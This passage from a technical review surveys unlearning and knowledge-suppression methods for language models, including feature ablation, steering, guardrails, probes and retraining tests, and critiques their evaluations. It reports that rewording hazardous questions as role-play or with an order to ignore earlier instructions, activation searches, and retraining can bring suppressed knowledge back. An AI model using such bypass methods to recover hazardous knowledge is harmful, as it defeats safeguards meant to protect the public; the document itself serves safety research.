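| None | 5.15% | 58.5 | 5.15% | 58.8 |
| 100 | 3.72% | 58.5 | 4.58% | 58.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 58.3 | 2.83% | 58.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 58.1 | 0.01% | 55.4 |

Zeroing 2,000 features reduced the number of prompts that drew out an address from about 680 to about one, out of 13,200. In Llama 2 7B, the same edit cut leakage from 2.92% to zero, and utility fell from 65.8 to 64.6.

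Zeroing may have worked here, though it failed on the biology question, because the team zeroed up to 2,000 features instead of one. The task is also easier to disrupt, because a model must get every character of an address right but can answer a four-option question from partial knowledge.

Ablation may harm the model more than the utility scores indicate. Each activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so zeroing 2,000 of them removes most of the activation at that token, yet average accuracy fell by only about three points. The three tests may not be very sensitive to such edits.

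Frikha and colleagues also subtracted a learned "email" direction from Gemma's features. At the strongest setting, the model leaked no addresses in response to 13,200 prompts, four for each of 3,300 people. If those people were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that the same four prompts would expose fewer than 0.1% of similar people. That is a useful bound on average disclosure, but it doesn't cover other prompts.

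All four prompts in *PrivacyScalpel* name a person, so a leakage rate based on them would miss addresses that a model reveals when the prompt names no one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test of this kind of prompt on GPT-J-6B, an older open-weight model whose training data included the Enron emails. The researchers prompted the model 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject were blank. On average, its replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails. The researchers didn't try to suppress anything, so the result doesn't show that Frikha and colleagues' edit would fail.

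### Whether the chosen feature matters

*Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the idea behind these edits. Adding a single direction to a model's activations made it produce more personal information across many prompts, and suppressing such directions reduced leakage while preserving text quality.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter check in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* and got much less encouraging results. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes that contained names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They tested three layers in each model. For each of the 36 combinations of model, layer and type of detail, they picked the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct detail. They then reversed the feature's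 sign, so that a strength of 3 became −3, and compared the effect with that of a change of the same size in a random direction.

By the usual measure, a fall of at least 0.3 in the average log-probability of the correct tokens, 17 of the 36 cases looked successful. A fall of 0.3 cuts a typical token's probability by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues also required the correct tokens to drop in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and both effects to be at least five times as large as those of the random push. Only one case, the feature for names at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, met all these criteria. In Gemma 2 9B, the random push suppressed names at layer 20 more than the chosen feature did in all 50 test pairs.

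Lee and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so they did not repeat Frikha and colleagues' experiment or cast doubt on its leakage rates. Their results do show that a fall in disclosure is poor evidence that the chosen feature carries the information. The edit that passed changed scores on medical and general tests by at most one point, while two of the edits that failed lowered scores by 12 to 34 points.

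### Intervening only on relevant inputs

One way to reduce the damage is to leave the model alone unless the input is about the forbidden subject. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, do this with a method called Dynamic SAE Guardrails. They look for features that are much stronger on hazardous text than on Wikipedia text, and choose a small set of them. For each input they calculate

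ρ = (tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active) ÷ (all tokens)

ρ is the share of an input's tokens on which the chosen features are active. If they are active on 12 tokens of a 40-token question, ρ is 30%. If ρ is above a threshold that 95% of Wikipedia passages stay below, the system clamps the features at every token. Other inputs go through the original model.

The team tested gemma-2-2b-it on the 522 WMDP biology questions that it answered correctly under every ordering of the options. After the edit, the model answered 29.6% of them correctly, compared with 50.0% after RMU and 59.2% after Farrell and colleagues' clamping. With each of the three methods, the model kept at least 99% of its original score on a selection of MMLU questions.

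This is a large improvement over constant clamping, but the comparison is somewhat generous. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues reported whichever setting gave the lowest WMDP score while keeping 99% of the MMLU score, so they chose the settings using the same scores they reported. The MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, but not harmless biology, where a detector of hazardous biology is most likely to raise false alarms.

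Li and colleagues' test-time method uses a detector instead of ablating features. The detector considers how often each feature is active, its peak strength, and its peak within the first 64 tokens. On WMDP cybersecurity questions, the method suppressed more than the weight-editing methods they compared it with, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. The trade-off is then between missed detections and false alarms. They found that some of the remaining harm to permitted answers came from the detector responding to the style of the forbidden examples. A detector that relies partly on style might also miss the same knowledge in a different style.

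### Writing the suppression into the weights

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without a clamp or detector. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the model itself to stop activating the features. It selects features that are more active on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field, then adjusts the weights to lower these features on the hazardous text while keeping activations on the harmless text close to the original.

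Ashuach and colleagues reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%. Accuracy on ordinary school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%, compared with 67.8% under RMU, and MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. They chose their settings on one half of the questions and reported results on the other half, so these figures are more reliable than those for Dynamic SAE Guardrails. However, the model's writing became less fluent on prompts about biological topics such as genetics and infection, with its score falling from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2.

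Wang and colleagues also use features to guide changes to the weights. They identify the features most and least active on cybersecurity text. Training then moves the model's activations on that text into the space spanned by the least active features' directions, while a penalty discourages weight changes outside the space spanned by the most active features' directions. In gemma-2-2b-it, WMDP cybersecurity accuracy fell from 37.6% to 23.9%, slightly below guessing, and the MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores each fell by less than two points. With RMU, WMDP cybersecurity accuracy fell to 27.1%, and two of the other three scores fell somewhat more than with Wang and colleagues' method.

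Facts about well-known people have proved harder to suppress. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) retrained a model so that a chosen person's name activates the features for names it has never seen instead of those for names it knows. Across 100 real people, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about the person fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, while its accuracy on other knowledge barely changed. This was the best result among the methods they compared, but they stopped training before accuracy on other knowledge could fall by more than 10%. They note that the older methods can suppress more without this limit, but often with severe side effects.

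### How the autoencoder changes the result

All of these methods depend on a trained autoencoder, and a different autoencoder can give a different result. Hatua and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 4,000 to 64,000 features at the layers of four small models (Llama 3.2 1B and three versions of GPT-2). They first taught each model facts about invented authors, then suppressed the features most specific to one author. They measured selectivity, defined as the rise in the model's prediction error on that author divided by the rise on the other authors. A selectivity of 1 means that the edit raises the error equally on both.

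In Llama, average selectivity rose from 3.1 with the smallest dictionary to 6.1 with the largest, and in GPT-2 Large it rose from 1.1 to 5.5. In GPT-2 Small it fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0. A larger dictionary may split a broad feature into narrower ones, which would make it easier to suppress one author without affecting others. The choice of layer also affected selectivity substantially, but no layer was reliably best across the models.

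Greater selectivity can come with more damage. Hatua and colleagues also report changes in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. In Llama, perplexity rose by 8.2 on the target author and 3.0 on the other authors with the smallest dictionary, and by 132.7 and 23.8 with the largest. The larger dictionary roughly doubled the selectivity but did about eight times as much harm to knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

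Dictionary size may not explain all of this. Their edit drops the reconstruction error, which can differ between autoencoders, and in the GPT-2 models they also weakened the penalty on feature strengths as the dictionary grew. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a suppression rate measured with one autoencoder will hold for another.

### Rewording and retraining

Several of the teams tested whether suppression still works when the questions change. Wang and colleagues rewrote the WMDP cybersecurity questions in four ways: as hypothetical scenarios, as role-play, with an order to ignore earlier instructions, and as part of a story. The original model scored 37.6% on the plain questions, and steering at −200 lowered this to 29.9%. On the reworded questions, the steered model scored between 33% and 42%, so rewording undid much or all of the suppression. The team's own method, which changes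 the weights, kept the score at or below 25% on all four sets.

Yamashita and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. Accuracy on paraphrased questions fell from 80.3% to 37.9%, but on prompts designed to bypass the edit it fell only from 82.4% to 56.3%.

In both studies the researchers fixed their prompts in advance, whereas a determined attacker would see which attempts failed, change them and try again.

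Suppression can also vary with the kind of disclosure. Muhamed and colleagues trained gemma-2-2b-it on a set of news articles and then applied their guardrails. The model's score for answering questions about the articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, but its score for continuing their text word for word fell only from 21.2 to 11.8. Some of the remaining 11.8 is probably chance overlap, since a model that had never seen the articles would also get some words right. Still, if the model had been tested only with questions, the suppression would have looked almost complete.

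The same team tested retraining, assuming an attacker could train the model through an API while the provider kept control of the clamp. They trained on the WMDP biology questions for ten passes. The RMU model's score recovered quickly. When the team applied the guardrails to the original model only after training, its score still rose slowly with each pass. With the guardrails active during training, the score stayed near guessing for about six passes and then began to rise. Training on the test questions can teach a model the answers from scratch, so the rise does not prove the old knowledge survived. Muhamed and colleagues say their method does not guarantee complete removal. Ashuach and colleagues say the same of CRISP and leave open whether it resists deliberate extraction.

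## Measurements inside the model: what remains after suppression

A model's answers alone don't show whether information about a subject has been removed or only suppressed. Researchers have therefore tested edited models on other tasks involving the same subject, and have trained other models to read the edited models' activations.

### Understanding French without writing it

Languages suit such a test because a model's comprehension of a language can be tested without having it write in that language. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) describes ablating a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models. The model largely stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its MMLU performance stayed intact. The paper concludes that such edits bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

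The result may not apply to a single fact such as a phone number, because French is a broad skill and a model may use different features to read it and to write it. Still, a developer who tested only whether the model wrote French would have wrongly concluded that it had lost the language.

### What a chosen set of features misses

An ablation affects only the features the researcher selects, and a subject may involve many others. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that ablating several French features of Gemma 2 2B together did more damage on French text than the sum of their separate effects. The features may partly substitute for one another. In *LangFIR* (2026), ablating two English features in Llama 3.1 8B barely changed the model's predictions on English text at most layers, possibly because English is spread over many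 features.

One reason is feature splitting, where a property that has one feature in a small dictionary can have two or more in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found strong evidence of this in Google's published autoencoders. In one autoencoder, detecting words that start with L took two features, while one was enough for N. A researcher who ablated only the better of the two L features would miss some of the words.

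The same paper measures feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. The penalty on feature strengths encourages this. Suppose an activation contains an "email address" direction and a perpendicular "company" direction, each with length 1. Two separate features would need a total strength of 2. A single "company email address" feature, pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.4. The autoencoder can therefore lower its penalty by using the combined feature for company addresses and leaving the general one at zero. Ablating the general feature then has no effect on company addresses, because its strength on them is already zero. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders, so a larger dictionary does not solve the problem.

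The list also depends on the autoencoder. Training starts from random numbers, and the researcher chooses the dictionary size and sparsity, so two autoencoders can divide the same activations differently. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, caution that the features depend on such settings and may not capture all of a model's internal behavior. Editing the features cannot change the reconstruction error, whatever the dictionary, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes.

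Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, checked how stable a list of top features is when the autoencoder stays the same. They studied LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over several passes. They ranked features by how much more active they were on cybersecurity text than on ordinary text and kept the top 64. When they redrew the sample of texts, two lists for the same stage of generation shared roughly 42 to 45 features. A list for an early stage and one for a late stage shared only about 16 to 27.

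They then trained the model to shrink its activations along the chosen features' directions at three layers. As controls, they did the same with 64 random features from the dictionary and with 64 random directions. The table shows percentage accuracy at one fairly strong setting.

| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| Random directions | 32.4 | 62.2 |
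| Random features | 30.2 | 61.7 |
| Chosen features | 26.8 | 60.3 |

Suppressing random features lowered the cybersecurity score almost four-fifths as much as suppressing the chosen features, which also did more damage elsewhere. When Seo and Kim let the models write their own answers to 100 cybersecurity questions, the model with the chosen features suppressed returned nothing for 91, and the one with random directions suppressed returned nothing for 90.

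The multiple-choice score did not show this because the test compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Together, those letters had a median probability of 98% in the original model and 0.2% after the chosen features were suppressed, so the test was then ranking four answers that the model would almost never give. As with Wang and colleagues' strongest steering, the low score is poor evidence about what the model knows.

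Matching the features to the stage of generation brought no clear benefit. Seo and Kim also found that early in generation, activations from ordinary text extended further along the chosen directions than those from cybersecurity text, even though the features were more active on cybersecurity text. A feature is inactive whenever an activation points away from its direction, but suppressing the whole direction changes those activations too.

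### Restoring features in image classifiers

Jang and colleagues tested unlearning in the opposite way, by putting features back. They took an image classifier pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned to sort images into ten classes, then applied twelve unlearning methods to make it forget one class, either birds or gas pumps. They used sparse autoencoders to find 20 features specific to birds and 40 specific to gas pumps. Ablating a class's features in the original classifier cut accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the others by about half a point at most.

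The team then ran the same image through the original and the unlearned classifier and changed each selected feature's strength in the unlearned one:

new strength = unlearned strength + α × (original strength − unlearned strength)

Setting α = 1 would copy the original strength exactly. The team used α = 10, so a feature with strength 2 in the original classifier and 0 in the unlearned one would get a strength of 20. They did this separately at layers 8, 9 and 10. The table gives the best percentage accuracy on the forgotten class from the three layers.

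| Method | Birds, unlearned | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, unlearned | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0 | 99.6 | 0 | 99.0 |
| Finetune | 46.9 | 94.0 | 0 | 84.7 |
| AdvNegGrad | 0 | 100 | 0 | 82.0 |
| RandomLabel | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.8 |
| Bad-T | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100 | 0 | 95.9 |
| SalUn | 0 | 96.3 | 0 | 100 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 27.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| EU-K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
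| L1-Sparse | 0 | 99.4 | 0 | 96.9 |
| SSD | 1.3 | 48.3 | 0 | 38.6 |
| UNSIR | 0 | 86.7 | 0 | 82.3 |

For eight of the twelve methods, restoration brought accuracy above 80% on both classes. The restored accuracy depended heavily on the layer. With SCRUB, accuracy on gas pumps was 0.5% after restoration at layer 9 and 95.9% at layer 10, so an auditor who checked only layer 9 would have thought the class was gone.

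Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class, but the first row makes this hard to accept as it stands. "Retrain" means training the pretrained classifier on the other nine classes only, yet restoration made it label about 99% of the pictures from the forgotten class correctly. They attribute this to general visual features kept from pretraining, which is plausible because the pretraining collection, ImageNet-21K, already included birds and gas pumps. However, the test also supplies information from the original classifier, amplified tenfold. A high score therefore shows that the later layers respond to the features, and doesn't establish that the unlearned classifier still computes them.

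A low score is also ambiguous. Jang and colleagues take the 0% score of EU-K, which resets some layers, as evidence of real deletion. But if the reset layers come after the point of restoration, they may be unable to use features that are still there.

### TOFU and MUSE

A better comparison is with a model that never had the information. *TOFU*, a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), makes such a model easy to produce. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They also train a second model on only the remaining authors, to show how the first would behave if it had forgotten perfectly. Because the authors are invented, neither model can have read about them before this training.

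For each question, TOFU calculates a truth ratio, which is the average length-adjusted probability of several wrong answers divided by that of a reworded correct answer. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's, and its p-value is called forget quality. As *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) explains, a high value means that the two sets of ratios are statistically indistinguishable. The test compares only the probabilities of certain answers, so the models may still differ internally.

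*MUSE*, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the unlearned model can continue the text word for word or answer questions about it, and whether someone could detect that the text was in the training data. It also tests how well the model keeps its other abilities and handles large or repeated removal requests. Of eight methods tested on models with 7 billion parameters, most reduced word-for-word copying and question answering to some extent, but only one avoided severely leaking whether the text had been in the training data.

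### Reading answers from the hidden layers

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning. They were nearly identical through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged only in the later ones. This suggests that any remaining knowledge may be in the earlier layers, and that unlearning mainly changed how the model turns its knowledge into an answer.

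Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tried to read the forgotten answers directly from an unlearned model's activations. At each layer, they attached a copy of the model's output layer as a decoder and trained it to produce the answers. They used 80% of the questions for training and the other 20% for testing. Unlike most earlier probes, which chose from a few options, this decoder writes out its answers.

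For one MUSE question, the model has to give the year a television presenter hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. After unlearning with NPO (negative preference optimization, which trains a model to make unwanted answers unlikely), the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last, answered 2005. The decoder also gave 2005 for models unlearned by two other methods.

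The same pattern also appeared on TOFU, MUSE and the WMDP biology questions. On the MUSE news articles, all the models had seemed successful because their answers contained very little word-for-word copying, but the decoders still recovered a substantial amount of the text from several layers. On WMDP biology, three methods reduced the hazardous-knowledge score of the model's own free-form answers to nearly zero, while the decoders scored much higher. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared, 31.2%, but leaked considerably more than the others in free-form answers, so it would have been a mistake to choose a method by its multiple-choice score here.

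### Why the output can hide what a layer holds

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far the output and the last hidden layer can differ. Let C be the text so far, R the model's last hidden state, and S the secret. The output layer turns R into one score per token, V = WR + b, and the model draws the next token Z according to those scores. The draw depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not affect it.

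Now choose a direction v and split the hidden state into parts:

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average hidden state, μ_S is the average position along v for a given secret, ζ is random variation along v with variance τ², and ξ is everything perpendicular to v. The direction is ε-insensitive if one step along it changes all the token scores by the same amount, give or take ε. The theorem gives two bounds:

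I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. N(μ_S) is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance if μ_S follows a normal distribution. The first bound is the minimum that the hidden state reveals about the secret, and it depends on the backbone, the layers before the output. The second bound is the maximum that the next token reveals about the secret beyond what the text so far reveals, and it shrinks as the output layer becomes less sensitive to v.

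For example, suppose μ_S is normally distributed with variance 3, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01. The hidden state then holds at least ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit about the secret, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The next token reveals at most 0.01² × 3 = 0.0003 nats, or about 0.0004 bits. Making the output layer even less sensitive would lower the limit on what the next token reveals without changing how much the hidden state holds.

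The proof assumes that ζ is normally distributed and that ζ and ξ are independent of both the text and the secret. A real language model usually computes its hidden state from the text with no randomness, so variation in that state cannot be independent of the text. The theorem therefore describes an idealized model with noise in its hidden state. The lower bound is also uninformative for a secret with a fixed list of possible values, such as a diagnosis, because μ_S then takes only a few values and its entropy power is zero.

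The basic idea doesn't need these assumptions. If the output layer ignores a direction, nothing written along it can affect the next token. The third number in the earlier example of Ana and Ben could be such a direction. This shows only that a gap is possible, since a particular model may have no such direction or may store nothing about the secret along it. If a model never learned the secret, μ_S would be the same for every value of S and the lower bound would be zero.

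### Whether a probe reads the answer or learns it

The standard objection to probes is that they are trained on the answers. Suppose a probe learns from one question that an invented author was born in Cairo. If the tester asks about the same author's birthplace, the probe needs only to detect the author's name in the activation to answer correctly, even if the model has retained nothing else about the author.

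Reisizadeh and colleagues tested their decoder on held-out questions, which rules out the possibility that it had simply memorized the answers to those questions. This may not be enough on TOFU, which has 20 questions about each fictional author. Because they split the data by question rather than by author, the decoder could learn an author's country from one question and use it to answer another. A stronger control is to train the same decoder on a model that never saw the data, where any correct answers must come from the decoder's own training or from guesswork. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not report this comparison, so their results don't show how much of the recovered text the unlearned models still contained.

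*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) includes a retrained model for comparison. Its probes try to tell from an activation whether a question belongs to the set the model was supposed to forget, not what the answer is. The paper estimates how much of this information the original and unlearned models share, with a maximum of 1 bit for a yes-or-no property. On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the estimate was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent (training that lowers the probability of the forgotten text), 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for the retrained model. The near-zero figure for the retrained model makes it unlikely that the probes created the signal.

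In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built models whose contents were known in advance. He taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birth cities of 108 invented people, drawn from 12 cities, and then tried to make them forget 48 of these people. For comparison, he trained models that had never been taught those 48, and others in which he froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones to suppress the answers. The activations in the frozen layers were identical to those of the model that knew the facts, so the information was still there.

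His probes were linear, meaning they could use only a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Each was tested on people who did not appear in its training prompts. A probe could therefore learn from other people's prompts what "Cairo" looks like in an activation, but it could not memorize that a test person was born there.

Kaleem scored each test by the chance that a randomly chosen person scored higher in the unlearned model than in the never-taught one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the models. The models' own answers gave 0.51 to 0.58, even though half of the comparison was with models known to hold the facts. Probes gave 0.81 to 0.91, but stayed close to 0.5 when comparing different never-taught models. This is good evidence that a probe can detect suppressed knowledge and doesn't simply give high scores whether or not the knowledge is there.

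A probe that finds nothing is less informative. After NPO and RMU were applied to Qwen3, Kaleem's probes identified the correct city for 10% to 17% of the people, about the same as the 10% in the never-taught model. Yet both unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than the never-taught one, so they had kept something that helped them relearn and that the probes did not detect. Linear guardedness would not rule this out either, because it covers only linear predictors.

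This may also explain why RMU did so well in Goel and colleagues' tests and so badly in those of Reisizadeh and colleagues. Goel's group used linear probes to detect a yes-or-no property, while Reisizadeh's group trained a decoder to write out answers. But the groups also used different models and data, and nobody has run both tests on the same unlearned model and compared it with a model that was never taught the information.

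### When the forgotten answer becomes too unlikely

Suppression can leave a trace even in the output probabilities. A model that never learned where someone was born would not be expected to rank the true city below the others. Kaleem found that every unlearned model gave the true city a far lower probability than the never-taught model did. In Qwen3, the average natural logarithm of that probability was −11.4 in the never-taught model. It was 8 lower after RMU and 23 to 46 lower after NPO. Some of the drop was general damage, because NPO also lowered the probabilities for people whom no model had been taught about. However, the drop was significantly larger for the forgotten people. Anyone who can see the probabilities may therefore notice the protected answer because its probability is unusually low.

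Lee and colleagues call this over-unlearning in MUSE, and count it as a privacy failure because it can reveal that the text was once in the training data. Over-unlearning complicates Reisizadeh and colleagues' proposal to train the model against the decoders so that they can no longer read the answers. On TOFU, their method lowered a standard measure of memorization from −1.8 to −104.6, while the other methods reached only −3.1 to −6.3. They treat the lowest figure as the best, but without a score for a model that was never taught the answers, −104.6 could equally mean that the method pushed the answers far below their natural level.

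After unlearning, a model can also name a person rarely or never, yet assign a higher probability to words associated with that person. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained several models to stop discussing particular real people. They counted how often each model still named the person, and compared the probability of associated words in the first ten steps of a reply before and after the edit. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the name appeared in 1.1% of replies and the probability of associated words fell to about a twentieth. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the name never appeared, but the associated words became three times as likely. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the name appeared in 3.3% of replies and the associated words became 11 times as likely. Mahmood and colleagues describe even their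 best results as evidence of a weaker internal representation, with no formal guarantee that the deletion is irreversible.

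## Recovery tests: whether suppressed knowledge can be brought back

Attempts to recover suppressed knowledge can reveal what probes miss, as Kaleem's relearning results suggest. Some researchers leave the edit in place and change the activations around it, while others train the edited model further and check what knowledge returns. Both must show that the recovered answer came from the model and not from the test.

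### Recovering an answer with the clamp still on

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested feature ablation itself. They clamped features in the usual way, keeping the reconstruction error, and studied only cases where the clamp had changed the model's behavior. For each case, they ran an automated search for a change to the clamped activation that would restore the original behavior. The search could not alter the weights, switch off the clamp or choose different features to clamp.

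Without a further restriction, the search could simply have turned the clamped features back up, which would show only that reversing an edit reverses its effect. Cui and colleagues prevented this with the help of the encoder formula, zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ). If a change δ is perpendicular to wᵢ, then wᵢ · δ = 0 and

wᵢ · (h + δ) + bᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

so feature i keeps exactly the same strength. The search could use only changes that were perpendicular to the encoder directions of all the clamped features.

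In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, the email feature's strength depends only on the first number. Changing Ana's ablated activation from (0.5, 3, 1) to (0.5, 3, 5) would leave the feature at zero but could still affect what the model writes. A search can change a real activation in many more directions. In Gemma 2 2B, clamping 20 features would rule out at most 20 of 2,304 independent directions.

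Cui and colleagues tested the clamp on WMDP biology questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. Counting each order separately, the clamp produced 91 wrong answers. The search restored the correct answer in 90 of these cases, with no measured drift in the clamped features. Without the restriction on moving those features, it restored all 91, but the features moved substantially. In a check on six of the cases, the smallest changes restored no answers, medium ones restored four, and larger ones restored all six.

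A second test used Targeted Probe Perturbation, a benchmark in which ablating the features for a class of text should stop a probe from detecting that class. The search made the probe detect the class again in 74.9% of suppressed cases on average, compared with 81.9% without the restriction. In 68.0% of cases, it did so without reactivating any ablated features.

The third test gave GPT-2 Small a name task, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The clamp made the model rank the wrong name above the right one in 37 prompts, and the search reversed this in all 37. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues found that the part of the added change that lay in the reconstruction error could produce nearly all of the recovery by itself.

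### What the search may have supplied

In the biology test, Cui and colleagues scored each change by how likely it made the model to choose the correct answer. They report no run in which they scored changes by a wrong answer instead. That comparison is important because specifying one of four options takes only two bits, which a change with thousands of adjustable numbers can easily encode, so the search could have supplied the correct answer rather than recovered it from the model.

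If the same search could make the model choose a wrong option just as often, the 90 restored answers would not be evidence of what the clamped model still knew. A model that had never learned the answers might produce the same result. If the search usually failed to make the model choose wrong options, that would be good evidence that the clamped model still favored the right ones. The finding about the reconstruction error has the same weakness, since the search put the change in that error.

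A similar objection applies to the probe benchmark. Moving the activation far enough along a linear probe's direction will always make the probe output the class. The restriction blocks this only if that direction lies entirely within the space spanned by the clamped features' encoder directions.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, give evidence that a search can supply answers itself rather than recover them from the model. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorized them, then used that copy to find a string of text to put before each question. Adding the string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Part of the rise may have come from the string helping the model use what it already knew. But they also estimate that a string of 100 tokens can hold about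 1,500 bits, enough for the roughly 1,430 bits of answers recovered in an earlier study of this kind. Cui and colleagues' search could supply even more information, since it could make a new change for each case.

These results are therefore stronger evidence that the clamp is incomplete than that the knowledge is still stored. They refute the idea that holding the chosen features constant also holds the model's behavior constant. The weights still hold the knowledge, since the clamp doesn't change them. It is unclear how much of the answer remains in the activation after the clamp, and a search that is given the answer in advance cannot measure this.

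The search needs access to the model's activations and gradients (which show how a small change would affect the output), so Cui and colleagues present it as a diagnostic, not a practical attack. The results don't show that a user with only a chat window could recover anything. They also say that recovery may not be possible for every clamp, and that other autoencoders or broader clamps might work better.

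The samples are also small. Cui and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 94.0% to 99.8% for the biology result, but calculate it as if the 91 cases were independent. Each question can contribute up to 24 cases, so the 91 cases may come from as few as four questions.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the answers they want to recover never enter the model. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

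I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer. The weights after unlearning must contain no information about the answer.

To test whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only suppressed it, researchers divide facts that are unrelated to each other into five groups. They make the model unlearn all five, retrain it on four, and ask about the fifth. Suppose the facts are randomly generated birth years. Learning that one invented person was born in 1961 gives no clue to when another was born. Retraining can make the model willing to answer questions about birth years again, but it cannot teach the years in the fifth group. If the model now gets those right, it must have kept them.

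Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning on a model that had never been trained on the birth years. After retraining on four groups, its best score on the fifth was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They also built a model that they knew still contained facts it didn't reveal. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers until it was 98% accurate, then trained only the second half to suppress some of the years. Accuracy on the suppressed years fell to 35%, and retraining on other people's years brought it back to 83%.

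They then tried the method on Llama 3 8B and knowledge from its original training: the dates of twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They used three unlearning methods, including RMU, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, in settings where unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%, but a model that knew nothing would still have a rate of 38% from guessing. After correcting for guessing, the unlearned model has regained about 80% of the original model's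 advantage over chance.

Stronger unlearning did not help much. When the team applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, the model became nearly useless, but retraining still recovered many of the dates.

The test depends on the facts being unrelated, which is harder to guarantee for real knowledge than for random birth years. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about them, so the questions evidently shared patterns. Deeb and Roger's check on birth years doesn't rule out such patterns in the historical dates or WMDP, and a similar check there would need a capable model that had never read about those subjects. Shared patterns could explain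 some of the recovered accuracy, but probably not a return almost to the original score.

A recovered score may also overstate how much usable knowledge has returned. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examines the answers that models got right on WMDP after retraining. Only 40% to 47% of these answers appeared genuine, and the rest came with contradictory reasoning or garbled text.

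Deeb and Roger got a different result when they first taught the birth years to an otherwise normal model and then unlearned them. Most were again recoverable after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% with the other two methods. Facts learned in a short extra round of training may be easier to erase than facts from the original training. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for real knowledge.

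### Relearning, rounding and pruning

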